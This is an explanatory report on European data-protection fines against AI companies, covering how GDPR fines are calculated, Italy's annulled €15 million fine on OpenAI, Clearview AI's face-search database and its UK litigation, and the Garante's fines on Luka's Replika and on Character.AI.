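# Data-protection fines on AI companies in Europe

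## How a European regulator fines an AI company

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on the use of information about people. It has applied since May 2018, and national regulators called data-protection authorities can fine companies that break it. They have fined a small number of AI companies. The main cases concern four American companies: Clearview AI, which sells a search engine for faces; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika; and Character.AI, which runs a chatbot service. The United Kingdom has left the EU but keeps its own version of the law, the UK GDPR, which its Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces.

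The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) applies to AI companies because its basic terms are so broad. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and "processing" covers almost anything a company can do with such data, from collecting it to erasing it. A photograph of someone on a public web page counts as personal data, as does a sentence about a named person in a chatbot's training text. The duties fall on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to use the data.

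### Whether the GDPR applies

Article 3 covers any company that has an establishment in the EU, even if its servers are elsewhere. Real activity through a stable arrangement is enough to count as an establishment, even without a registered subsidiary. Article 3 also covers a company with no European presence if it offers goods or services, including free ones, to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Monitoring includes tracking people online to profile them.

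Whether a company is "offering" a service to people in the EU can be disputed. According to the law's preamble, the company must envisage serving them, and a local language or currency is a sign that it does. Their being able to open its website is not enough. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free service with, by its own account, an interface only in English. It later argued that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered the service and used it. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, rejected this argument in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which fined OpenAI €15 million. The Garante relied on the provider's intention to offer the service. It inferred that intention from the release of a free, easy online product available worldwide, and from the fact that OpenAI and its outside lawyers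 had started on their GDPR paperwork by 11 January 2023. By the preamble's standard, this reasoning is rather weak for the first weeks, because a free website that anyone can open comes close to mere accessibility. OpenAI raised the point again in court, but the judge decided the case on another ground and did not rule on it.

### Which authority may act

By default, each authority acts on its own territory. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to one lead authority for data use that affects people in several countries. The lead authority is that of the country where the company has its only or main establishment. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has been OpenAI's lead authority since 15 February 2024.

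A lead authority must cooperate with the other authorities concerned, which can object to its draft decision. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's appeal, the other authorities can also handle matters that concern only their own country, take provisional measures in urgent cases, and act where the lead authority chooses not to take up a case.

A company without an establishment in the EU gets no lead authority. Each national authority may then investigate and fine the company over people in that authority's country, and several may do so at once. Clearview AI, which had no European office, was in this position, as was OpenAI when a bug exposed some users' details to other users in March 2023. OpenAI notified the Irish authority within the deadline and expected it to inform the others. The Garante, Italy's authority, held that OpenAI should have notified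 every authority whose residents were affected, including Italy's, where 440 people were potentially involved.

The GDPR has no explicit rule on which authority should decide a case when a company opens its European office during an investigation. In March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma annulled the fine that Italy's regulator, the Garante, had imposed on OpenAI, because the Irish authority had become the lead authority before the Garante decided.

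Britain has been outside the lead-authority system since 31 December 2020, when the article on lead authorities was removed from the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*. A company with an office in Dublin can therefore still face a separate British case.

### The duties that recur in AI cases

Article 6 allows a company to use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases, such as the person's consent, a contract with that person, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. A company that trains a model on scraped text, copied automatically from public web pages, can hardly get consent from everyone whose data it includes. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest. The company must also be able to prove that it complies, so a regulator can find it in breach for inadequate documentation alone.

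Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An ordinary photograph yields biometric data only when software turns the face into measurements that can identify the person.

Articles 12 to 14, on transparency, require a company to tell people in plain language who is using their data, for what purpose and on what legal basis. This includes people whose data the company got from elsewhere, unless telling them would take disproportionate effort. Article 25 requires data protection by design, or building safeguards into a product from the start. The Garante applied it to a chatbot that launched without any check on users' ages. Article 33 requires a company to notify the authority of a data breach, where feasible within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

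An authority that finds a violation can also order the company to stop, change or delete something, whether or not it imposes a fine. Disobeying this corrective order is a further violation, which the law treats as serious.

### How authorities set the amount

Article 83 has no minimum fine. It has two ceilings:

- For breaches of the duties on design and breach notification, the ceiling is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
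- For breaches of the rules on legal basis, biometric data and transparency, and for disobeying an order, it is €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher.

The percentage limits are higher than the fixed limits when a company's turnover exceeds €500 million. The turnover used is from the year before the decision, and it can include the whole corporate group.

An authority must also show intent or negligence. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in December 2023 but set a low threshold. A company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not know it was infringing the GDPR. OpenAI argued that it was a research organisation and had not planned for a major consumer service. The Garante replied that a company must comply even before its product succeeds, and called the negligence serious.

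Between zero and the ceiling, authorities have wide discretion. To bring their methods closer together, the body in which they all sit published the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023), which set out five steps:

1. The authority sorts the conduct. Breaches that arise from the same or linked uses of data share one ceiling, that of the gravest breach. Unrelated breaches get separate fines, each under its own ceiling.
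2. It picks a starting amount. It grades the seriousness of the breach by its nature, scale and duration, by the company's intent or negligence, and by the kind of data involved. Low seriousness gives a starting amount of up to 10% of the ceiling, medium 10 to 20%, and high 20 to 100%. The authority may then scale this down for a smaller company.
3. It raises or lowers the sum for aggravating and mitigating circumstances. A clean record earns no reduction, and neither does ordinary cooperation, because the law expects both.
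4. It checks that the result stays under the ceiling.
5. It asks whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjusts it if necessary.

The reduction for size in the second step can be very large.

| Company's annual turnover | Share of the starting amount that the authority may use |
|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | 0.2–0.4% |
| €2–10 million | 0.3–2% |
| €10–50 million | 1.5–10% |
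| €50–100 million | 8–20% |
| €100–250 million | 15–50% |
| €250–500 million | 40–100% |
| Above €500 million | No reduction |

One of the Board's examples is a start-up dating app with a turnover of €500,000 that sells its customers' sensitive data. The seriousness is high, so the starting amount is between €4 million and €20 million. The authority in the example then reduces this to 0.25% of that amount, or between €10,000 and €50,000. The €20 million figure is therefore a poor guide to the fine a small AI company can expect.

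The guidelines do not make fines predictable. The Board writes that the calculation is "no mere mathematical exercise", and authorities may choose not to reduce a fine for a company's size and need not publish their starting amounts.

### The OpenAI fine, worked through

The Garante followed these guidelines in its OpenAI decision. OpenAI's turnover in 2023 was $1.03 billion, or about €948.5 million, so both percentage ceilings applied. The 4% ceiling was about €37.9 million and the 2% ceiling was about €19 million. The company was too large to qualify for a reduction based on size.

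The Garante treated the failures on transparency, legal basis and design as linked, with transparency the most serious, and set one fine for all three. It treated the unreported data breach and OpenAI's failure to run the Italian media information campaign it had ordered in April 2023 as separate matters.

| Breach | Seriousness | Ceiling | Fine | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, legal basis and design | High | €37.9 million | €9 million | 24% |
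| Data breach not reported to the Garante | Low | €19 million | €320,000 | 1.7% |
| Disobeying the order to run a campaign | High | €37.9 million | €5.68 million | 15% |

The total of €15 million was 1.58% of turnover. Because the three fines were separate, their ceilings add up as well, and the theoretical maximum was about €95 million. For a breach of high seriousness the guidelines suggest starting at €7.6 million or more. The €9 million is near the bottom of that range and the €5.68 million is below it. Both are permissible, since later steps can pull a fine under its starting range, but the Garante published no starting amounts and did not explain how it reached either figure. (In the formal order at the end of the decision it cites Article 32, on security, although its reasoning concerns Article 33, on notification.)

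The Garante graded the linked breaches as high because the technology was new and spreading fast, and personal data were central to OpenAI's business. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the training data could have affected every Italian with information on the public web. The data probably included sensitive data and children's data. The breaches had lasted only four months, but the Garante gave OpenAI no credit for that because they had ended only when it intervened. It graded the data breach that OpenAI had not reported to it as low because few Italians were involved, the data were of an ordinary kind, OpenAI fixed the bug quickly, and the company had told the Irish regulator.

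The decision lists two aggravating factors. OpenAI bore a high degree of responsibility because it had launched without adequate safeguards, and the breaches had given it a competitive advantage and therefore a financial benefit. OpenAI denied any economic gain, and the Garante did not put a figure on the benefit. The Garante counted as mitigating factors OpenAI's rewritten and more prominently placed privacy notice, its new age gate, and its steps to limit personal data in training. This was fairly generous, because the Garante had itself ordered several of those measures, and under the Board's guidelines obeying an order does not in itself earn a reduction.

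Under Italian law, OpenAI could then have settled the case by paying half the fine, €7.5 million, within 60 days, but it went to court instead.

### From the announcement to the money

Outside Denmark and Estonia, where authorities cannot issue fines themselves, a fine binds the company unless it appeals. Article 78 of the GDPR guarantees the right to appeal, and the appeal goes to the courts of the country where the authority is based. A company fined in three countries therefore has to bring three cases to contest them all. National law sets the deadline for appealing, which in Italy is 30 days, or 60 for a company based abroad.

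A court may suspend the fine while it considers the appeal. In March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma suspended OpenAI's €15 million fine, on condition that the company provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full amount, payable on first demand. OpenAI had asked the court to annul the fine or, failing that, to reduce it. A year later the court annulled the fine and released the guarantee. A company no longer owes an annulled fine unless a higher court restores it.

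If the company neither appeals nor pays, the authority has to collect the fine. The Garante's decision gave OpenAI 30 days to pay in full if it did not settle, after which enforcement under Italian law could begin. Such enforcement works best against a company with an office or a bank account in the country, because otherwise the authority has little to seize.

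## Clearview AI and the fines for its face database

Clearview AI is the clearest case of a company with few assets in Europe for an authority to seize. Five European authorities have fined it since 2022, and there is no public record that it has paid any of the fines.

### How the face search works

Clearview's main product is a search engine that takes a photograph of a face and returns other pictures of the same person. The First-tier Tribunal, the British court that first heard the company's appeal, took evidence from Clearview's general counsel on how the search engine works. The Upper Tribunal quoted the lower court's findings at length in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025).

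Clearview uses programs called crawlers to copy pictures from public web pages. With each picture, they also copy the page's address, any caption and, on social media, the profile's name and text. They cannot access password-protected pages. Clearview's own general crawler skips sites that have instructions excluding search engines, but its outside contractors' crawlers ignore those instructions.

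Software then discards the pictures without faces. For each remaining face, an algorithm produces a vector, a long list of numbers that serves as a template. Similar faces produce similar vectors, which the database stores near each other to speed up searches. In October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day.

A client, such as a police force, uploads a photograph. The system converts it to a vector, compares that with the stored vectors and returns up to 120 pictures in order of similarity. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle a weaker one, but the client has to judge whether the pictures show the same person. Each result links to the page it came from, so a client can use a photograph of a stranger to find their name, workplace or friends. The sample results that the tribunal saw showed, among other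 things, whether people were in a relationship, smoked or had an arrest record.

### Why regulators found it unlawful

In the British case, Clearview did not dispute that the pictures are personal data. The First-tier Tribunal found that the facial vectors are biometric data under Article 9 of the GDPR, because they exist to tell one person from another. Clearview therefore needs a legal basis under Article 6 for copying the pictures and an exception under Article 9 for the vectors.

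Clearview has difficulty with both. It did not ask the people in its database for consent. It could try to rely on legitimate interest, but France's authority, the CNIL, rejected that because people who put a photograph online do not expect a company to feed it into a face search for the police. Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interest. Its nearest exception, for data that a person has "manifestly made public", fits badly because friends, employers and newspapers post many of the pictures, and someone who publishes their own portrait has not published a template of their face.

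The other breaches mostly follow from the same design. Clearview copied billions of pictures without telling the people in them, and several authorities found that it also mishandled requests from people who asked what data it held on them.

### The fines and orders

Hamburg's authority acted first, in January 2021, after a resident complained. It found Clearview's biometric profile of him unlawful and moved to have the company delete the template of his face. It did not fine Clearview or extend the order to anyone else.

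In 2021 campaign groups, including the British charity Privacy International, filed complaints against Clearview in five countries. The charity's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* reports that regulators in all five found the company's conduct illegal. Because Clearview had no lead authority, each regulator decided for its own territory. Four of the five fined the company, and the Dutch authority also fined it in 2024.

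| Date | Authority | Amount | Main breaches | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Italy | €20 million | Legal basis, biometric data, transparency, access to one's own data | Stop collecting; delete data on people in Italy |
| May 2022 | United Kingdom | £7,552,800 | Legal basis, biometric data, transparency, access and deletion rights, no impact assessment | Stop collecting; delete data on UK residents |
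| July 2022 | Greece | €20 million | Legal basis, biometric data, transparency, access | Stop collecting; delete data on people in Greece |
| October 2022 | France | €20 million | Legal basis, access and deletion rights, failure to cooperate | Stop and delete within two months, or pay €100,000 a day |
| April 2023 | France | €5.2 million | Failure to show that it had obeyed the 2022 order | None new |
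| September 2024 | Netherlands | €30.5 million | Legal basis, biometric data, transparency, access | Stop the breaches, or pay up to €5.1 million more |

The dates are those of the decisions, except for the Dutch fine, which is dated by its announcement in September 2024. The second French sum is the daily penalty that fell due, and equals 52 days at the daily rate. The British decision cites the most provisions: Articles 5, 6, 9, 14 to 17, 21, 22 and 35. Besides the duties in the table, these cover the law's general principles, the right to object and the limits on automated decisions.

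Austria is the only one of the original five countries that did not fine Clearview. In May 2023 its data-protection authority upheld a complaint and ordered Clearview to delete the complainant's data and appoint a representative in the EU.

The fines were large for a small company. Italy, Greece and France each imposed the fixed maximum of €20 million. They did so before the European Data Protection Board finalised its guidelines in 2023, which allow large reductions for companies with low turnover. The Dutch fine came after the guidelines but was even higher. It could exceed €20 million because an authority may fine unrelated breaches separately. The British fine was much lower, the equivalent of €9 million, for largely the same conduct.

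### Clearview's defence in the British courts

Clearview has argued that European law does not apply to it. It had no office in the UK, and by the time the ICO fined it, its clients were in the United States and in countries such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico. Earlier, between June 2019 and March 2020, clients in the UK had run 721 searches on a trial basis.

Clearview had no British customers left, so the ICO relied on the rule that covers foreign companies whose use of data is related to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK. Clearview appealed in June 2022, and the First-tier Tribunal considered jurisdiction first. It heard the case that November and gave its decision on 17 October 2023.

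The tribunal partly agreed with the ICO on monitoring. It reasoned that a description of behaviour needs a verb, so smoking, working somewhere or meeting someone counts as behaviour, but height and hair colour do not. Police forces that use Clearview to find out what people do are monitoring them. In the tribunal's view, Clearview itself was not monitoring anyone, because turning faces into numbers and sorting them is "an automated, mathematical exercise" that reveals nothing about what anyone does. But its clients could not monitor anyone this way without the database, so Clearview's work was "related to" monitoring. The tribunal observed that, on any other reading, a company could escape the law by having a separate firm do the monitoring.

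The ICO lost on a different provision. The GDPR does not apply to an activity "which falls outside the scope of Union law", and the British version has the same exclusion. Both sides accepted that European law cannot govern what foreign governments do. Clearview gave unchallenged evidence that all its clients, including private contractors, did law-enforcement or national-security work. The tribunal concluded that Clearview's own processing also fell outside the law's scope, and that the ICO had no power to fine it.

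The ICO appealed. Clearview's general counsel, Jack Mulcaire, called the appeal "meritless" in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*. Three judges of the Upper Tribunal heard the appeal in June 2025 and ruled for the ICO on 6 October.

#### Foreign clients

The Upper Tribunal read the exclusion much more narrowly. It took the words to refer to matters that the EU's member states have kept for themselves, such as their own national security, and not to foreign states or their suppliers. Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, had compared the EU to a members' club, but the judges used the comparison against Clearview, reasoning that it would be strange for a club's rules to deal with people who never joined.

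International law shields foreign governments from regulation by other states, and sometimes also protects a private company acting as a state's agent. Proops argued that Clearview's processing and its client's merge during a search, like "two sides of the same coin", so regulating the company means indirectly regulating a foreign police force. Proops expressly did not claim that Clearview was anyone's agent.

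The judges did not accept that Clearview's work merges with its clients'. The client uploads a picture, then Clearview searches its database and sends a report, and neither takes part in the other's task. The judges also asked why only the moment of the search should count. Relying on that moment seems the decisive weakness in Clearview's argument, since most of what the ICO objected to, copying the pictures and making the templates, happens before any police force asks for anything. Foreign police can do their work without Clearview, as Proops accepted, though deleting British faces would leave them with a poorer tool.

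Clearview also had to prove that the private contractors were exercising state authority, and the general statement that they did law-enforcement or security work was too vague to prove it.

#### What counts as monitoring

The judges also disagreed with the lower tribunal's view that Clearview does no monitoring of its own. They accepted an example from one of the ICO's barristers, in which a hotel that leaves a camera recording in its lobby is monitoring its guests even if nobody ever watches the footage, because it recorded them so that someone could look if needed. Clearview's crawlers likewise gather pictures and details of people's lives, and its software arranges them by person, ready for a client.

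Clearview objected that it sorts the pictures by face, not by behaviour. The judges thought this missed the point, because anyone who wants to follow people's behaviour will sort the material by person. They added that even if only Clearview's clients were monitoring behaviour, its processing would still be related to that monitoring, as the First-tier Tribunal had found.

The First-tier Tribunal found that people in Britain were less likely to turn up in searches by foreign police, and Clearview said it could not know whether any client had ever used its results to monitor someone there. This is a real gap in the ICO's case if a court decides that only the clients monitor people, although the tribunal thought such monitoring more likely than not. Who searches for people later hardly matters if the court decides that Clearview itself monitors them by building the database.

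Proops conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" if the words were given their ordinary meaning. The company's case depended on a principle that courts should read laws with effects abroad as narrowly as possible. The judges found that no such principle applied to a provision expressly written to apply abroad.

The judges accepted that merely gathering data about behaviour is unlikely to count as monitoring. They relied on the fact that the data was sorted by person and meant for later profiling. Companies that scrape text to train chatbots do not usually sort it by person, so this reasoning would be harder to use against them.

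#### What is still undecided

The ICO won on three of its four grounds, all but the one concerning the British trial period. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal, which must now treat the ICO as having had jurisdiction and decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine is right. As the law firm RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) points out, the Upper Tribunal did not decide whether the fine should stand, so the headline saying that the judges had reinstated it overstated the ruling.

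That hearing has been delayed because the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission on 19 December 2025 to go to the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, bases its account of the issues on the written argument of Privacy International, which supports the ICO and so is not a neutral source on Clearview's position.

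On that account, to win, Clearview must persuade the court that it does not monitor anyone itself. It must also show either that its work is not "related to" its clients' monitoring or that the law exempts work done for foreign states. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business.

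No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the First-tier Tribunal still has to hear the rest of its appeal, so the May 2022 fine could easily remain in dispute well into 2027. British law bars the ICO from collecting the fine while an appeal is pending.

### Collecting the money

In continental Europe, litigation is not the main obstacle to enforcing the fines. Clearview, for instance, lost its right to appeal the Dutch decision because it did not object in time. Mulcaire dismissed that fine as unlawful and unenforceable, and the record so far supports him on enforceability.

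Clearview says it has no place of business and no customers in the EU. If so, regulators would have to collect their fines from its assets in the United States. Courts there have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' fines and penalties, though they may enforce foreign judgments for money that one private party owes another. The GDPR requires foreign companies within its scope to appoint a representative in the EU, which Clearview had not done. But a regulator that cannot collect its original fine gains little by imposing another for this failure.

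France's daily penalty had the same problem. Such penalties work by making delay expensive, but a company that does not expect to pay the first €20 million has little reason to fear another €5.2 million. In *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), an article for the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, Julie Vlačihová treats Clearview as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and judges that the test is going badly.

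The orders to delete data are no easier to enforce, and Clearview would have trouble carrying them out completely even if it wanted to. After settling a case in Illinois in May 2022, it blocked pictures whose data placed them in the state and stopped making templates from pages with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. But Clearview had estimated that January that only about 2% of the images in its database carried location coordinates. A picture of a Greek citizen on an American website may have no data linking it to Greece. The Illinois case does suggest, though, that Clearview will change its product under legal pressure in the United States.

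Regulators have had more success with users of the service. In February 2021 Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that using it would be illegal. Such measures can shut the company out of a country's market, but the faces of people in that country remain in the database for clients elsewhere.

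The other approach is to pursue Clearview's directors. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could hold them personally liable. He argued that directors are responsible if they know of a violation, can stop it and choose not to. No fine on a director has become public.

In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law treats some data-protection violations as crimes, whereas a fine under the GDPR is not a criminal penalty. The complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate, and they would still have to bring charges and detain the accused. The threat is greatest for managers who want to travel to Europe.

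## The fines on OpenAI, Replika and Character.AI

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI, Luka (the maker of Replika) and Character.AI. All three answered its questions. They run chatbots that people in Europe use, so they have more to lose than Clearview, which can largely ignore Europe's regulators because it says it has no customers there.

### The ChatGPT ban of 2023

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. OpenAI traced the bug to an open-source library and fixed it the same day. The Garante learned of it from the press and opened an investigation that soon extended well beyond the bug. OpenAI had told people little about how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for training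 on it, and let anyone sign up without an age check. ChatGPT also sometimes produced false statements about people.

On 30 March the Garante's president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy, which meant switching ChatGPT off there. Twelve days later the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI took nine measures.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had taken the first seven measures ordered by the Garante. It published a notice about training, with a link that people would see before signing up. It set up a form for objecting to the use of personal data or asking for deletion, and another that let users keep their chats out of training. The Garante had told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and the company chose legitimate interest instead of consent. New users now had to give a date of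 birth. OpenAI refused those under 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed.

Correcting false statements was harder. OpenAI said it would try to fix them through further training. If that failed, it would stop ChatGPT from giving out any of the person's information.

The eighth measure was a real age check, for which OpenAI hired the company Yoti. Users in Italy could let Yoti estimate their age from a selfie, scan an identity document or authorise a small card payment. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the user had passed. Its selfie estimates were off by 1.79 years on average.

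The ninth measure was a public information campaign, which the Garante wanted on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI presented an interview with its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica*, advertisements in two newspapers, a web page and a plan for a video. It had agreed none of this with the Garante, which objected strongly. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages, but the Garante thought the plans too modest and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

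### The findings against OpenAI

The Garante formally charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024, decided the case on 2 November and announced the €15 million fine on 20 December. It found five breaches and, apart from the campaign, judged only what OpenAI had done up to the day of the ban.

OpenAI had reported the bug that caused the data breach only to the Irish authority, on 23 March 2023, with a breakdown of affected users by country. It said it had chosen Ireland because it was about to open a subsidiary there. It didn't form the subsidiary until the next day, so it had no lead authority when it made the report.

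The Garante held that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before it began training. OpenAI's impact assessment, which covers the risks to people's data, existed only as a draft from February 2023. Its assessment of its legitimate interest against people's rights had no date. OpenAI said it began this paperwork in January 2023. If the law applied from ChatGPT's release, as the Garante held, OpenAI came close to conceding the point.

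The Garante established that OpenAI had failed to show it had chosen a legal basis in time. This finding is narrower than the regulator's statement, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Italy's Privacy Watchdog Fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's Violations*, that OpenAI trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". It leaves open whether legitimate interest can justify training on scraped text.

**Transparency.** OpenAI's privacy notice was available only in English, was hard to find when signing up, and covered only users, not people whose data OpenAI had taken from the web. Even for users, it listed vague purposes such as "to conduct research" without matching them to kinds of data. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts and papers it had published since 2016, and to a pop-up telling users that its trainers might read their chats. The pop-up is a fair answer for users, but it doesn't reach people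 who have never opened ChatGPT, and they are unlikely to read a technical paper on GPT-3.

**Age checks.** OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18, but the company checked neither. It argued that no Italian or European law requires age verification, that it did not aim ChatGPT at children, and that it filtered harmful content for everyone. The GDPR has no express rule on age checks, but the Garante derived the duty from the general requirement to build in safeguards.

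OpenAI called the dispute over the campaign a misunderstanding. It said it had no marketing department at the time and had acted quickly and in good faith.

Two of the original charges are missing from the Tribunale di Roma's later list of the breaches in the decision. One concerned Article 8, on children's consent, which OpenAI said applies only where a company relies on consent. The other concerned ChatGPT's false statements about people. The Garante probably considered these a continuing breach, and it sent its files on continuing breaches to Ireland.

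Besides the fine, the Garante ordered a new campaign lasting six months. OpenAI's appeal suspended that order automatically.

### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI gave the court in Rome ten grounds for annulment. The judge, Damiana Colla, found the first sufficient, which was that the Garante no longer had the power to decide.

OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, but the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's European establishment only on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had brought its charges, but it did not reach a decision until more than eight months later. The judge accepted that the Garante had opened the case lawfully, so the remaining question was whether it could finish the case once OpenAI had a lead authority.

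The GDPR has no express rule on this, so the judge relied on Opinion 8/2019 of the European Data Protection Board. The Board adopted it in July 2019 at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. It is not binding, but the judge treated it as an authoritative guide. According to the Board, if a company from outside Europe sets up its main or only European establishment while a case is pending, the case passes to the authority of that country, unless an authority has already taken a final decision. The Board preferred this cut-off because it is objective and reduces the risk that two authorities claim the same case, or that none does.

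The Garante had tried to divide the case, keeping the breaches it considered finished before 15 February 2024 and sending the continuing ones to Ireland. In its defence it cited a passage in which the Board describes the questions in the opinion as "mainly" about continuing breaches. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and took the Board to mean just that a company is more likely to move during a long breach than a short one.

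The judge also had a practical objection. If the power to decide depended on how long a breach had lasted, a court would have to examine the breach before it knew whether the right authority had brought the case. Different parts of the same case could also end up with different authorities, as had happened here.

The Garante also argued that the rules in force when a breach occurs should determine who can punish it. The judge answered that only the facts had changed, not the rules. Other authorities with ChatGPT cases had passed their files to Ireland, which the judge took as confirmation. The exceptions that let a national authority act alone did not apply.

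The argument from "mainly" is rather weak. It shows that the Board did not limit itself to continuing breaches, but not that it had considered breaches that ended before a company set up in Europe. In May 2024 the Board's own ChatGPT taskforce wrote in a footnote to a report that pending cases should move to the lead authority for breaches of a "continuing or continuous nature". The footnote, described in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), fits the Garante's reading at least as well as the court's. The practical objection is more persuasive, because the date of a decision is much easier to establish than the end of a breach.

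The judge annulled the whole decision, including the requirement to run a new campaign, and left each side to pay its own legal costs because the case raised new questions. The judge did not examine the breaches, so the judgment does not clear OpenAI of them.

### Who could still punish the breaches

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and Monga, who work on AI regulation in Grenoble, argue that the court took the case from Italy without showing that Ireland could decide it. A lead authority gets its power from a company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI's alleged breaches around the launch came before the Irish authority recognised any establishment there. If Ireland has no power over those breaches either, nobody may be able to punish them, a situation they call "an enforcement vacuum".

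DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, illustrates how far the problem could reach. It has no European establishment, and about a dozen authorities are investigating it separately. If it opened an office in one EU country and had it recognised a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would invalidate that fine and end every other pending case. Yet the new lead authority might be unable to punish conduct in other countries that had ended before the office existed.

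A company could therefore gain a lot by opening an office late in an investigation, but it is less clear whether it would escape altogether. Under the Board's opinion, a transferred case should continue before the lead authority, which would make little sense if that authority could not decide it. If Ireland chose not to take up the launch breaches, Italy might conceivably get another chance. But neither point is binding law on past conduct, and Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the matter.

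Ireland has not yet publicly tested the case against OpenAI. In June 2026, the law firm ADVANT Nctm presumed in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* that the Irish authority would take up the charges, but named no step it had taken. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that no other authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, although an official at one had said soon after the Italian fine that its own decision was ready.

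The Garante received the ruling on 19 March 2026, before the court had published its reasons. It had not decided at that time whether to appeal, and it is unclear whether it has since. ADVANT Nctm described the Italian part of the case as closed "for now".

### Luka and Replika

The Garante acted against Replika before it acted against ChatGPT. Luka promotes Replika as a virtual companion that can improve a user's mood, and users can make it a friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop using the data of people in Italy, because the chatbot gave unsuitable replies to children and vulnerable people. Luka blocked Italian users.

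According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), which imposed the fine, the authority offered in June 2023 to suspend the block on six conditions. These included a clearer privacy notice, an age gate, a way to report inappropriate replies, and a "cooling-off period" to stop a child refused by the age gate from trying again with a different date of birth.

Luka set the cooling-off period at 24 hours. It would recognise a refused user by their account details or by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. The cookie is weak protection, since anyone can delete it or use another browser. Luka would also use software to look for users who said in conversation that they were under 18, and would ask them to confirm their age. For Italy, it promised to remove sexual conversations and to offer romantic ones only in a paid version, where the payment card would be a further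 age check.

Luka had relied on its contract with users as the legal basis for using their data. IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* explains that this basis fails for minors because they cannot make binding contracts under Italian law. Luka replied that Replika was for adults only, and that users who volunteered sensitive details in a chat had explicitly consented to the use of those details. This interprets consent too broadly, particularly for a product that invites people to confide in it.

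The Garante fined Luka €5 million on 10 April 2025. It announced the fine on 19 May in the press release *AI* (2025), which gave three main findings. By the day of the block, Luka had not identified the legal bases for what it did with people's data, its privacy notice was inadequate in several respects, and it had no age check at registration or during use. The age checks Luka had added since were still deficient, so the Garante also ordered it to comply with the GDPR.

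At the same time, the Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains the model behind Replika. It asked what data the company uses, how it assesses the risks, and whether it anonymizes the data. Luka had earlier told the Garante that the training material consisted of users' reactions, their ratings of conversations, and short snippets of chat for context. Luka says it removes names and other identifiers from the snippets and shuffles them. The Garante has not announced a result.

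Luka has appealed against the fine. The Garante describes the appeal as pending, and no judgment has become public. The Rome ruling on OpenAI could help Luka. Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, but the Garante still decided the case itself. If a court accepted Luka's claim, the Dutch authority would have been the lead authority well before the fine.

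### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create and chat with fictional characters, and it was open to teenagers at the time of the investigation. The Garante began investigating its operator, Character Technologies, on 7 November 2024 and fined it €158,000 on 3 July 2026.

According to *AI* (2026), a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, the Garante found that the company had informed people poorly about how it used their data and had been late in completing its impact assessment and appointing an EU representative. The GDPR requires both steps to help prevent problems or resolve them early. An impact assessment should be done before a risky product is released, and a representative gives people and regulators a contact in Europe. Appointing a representative does not bring in a lead authority, because a representative does not count as an establishment.

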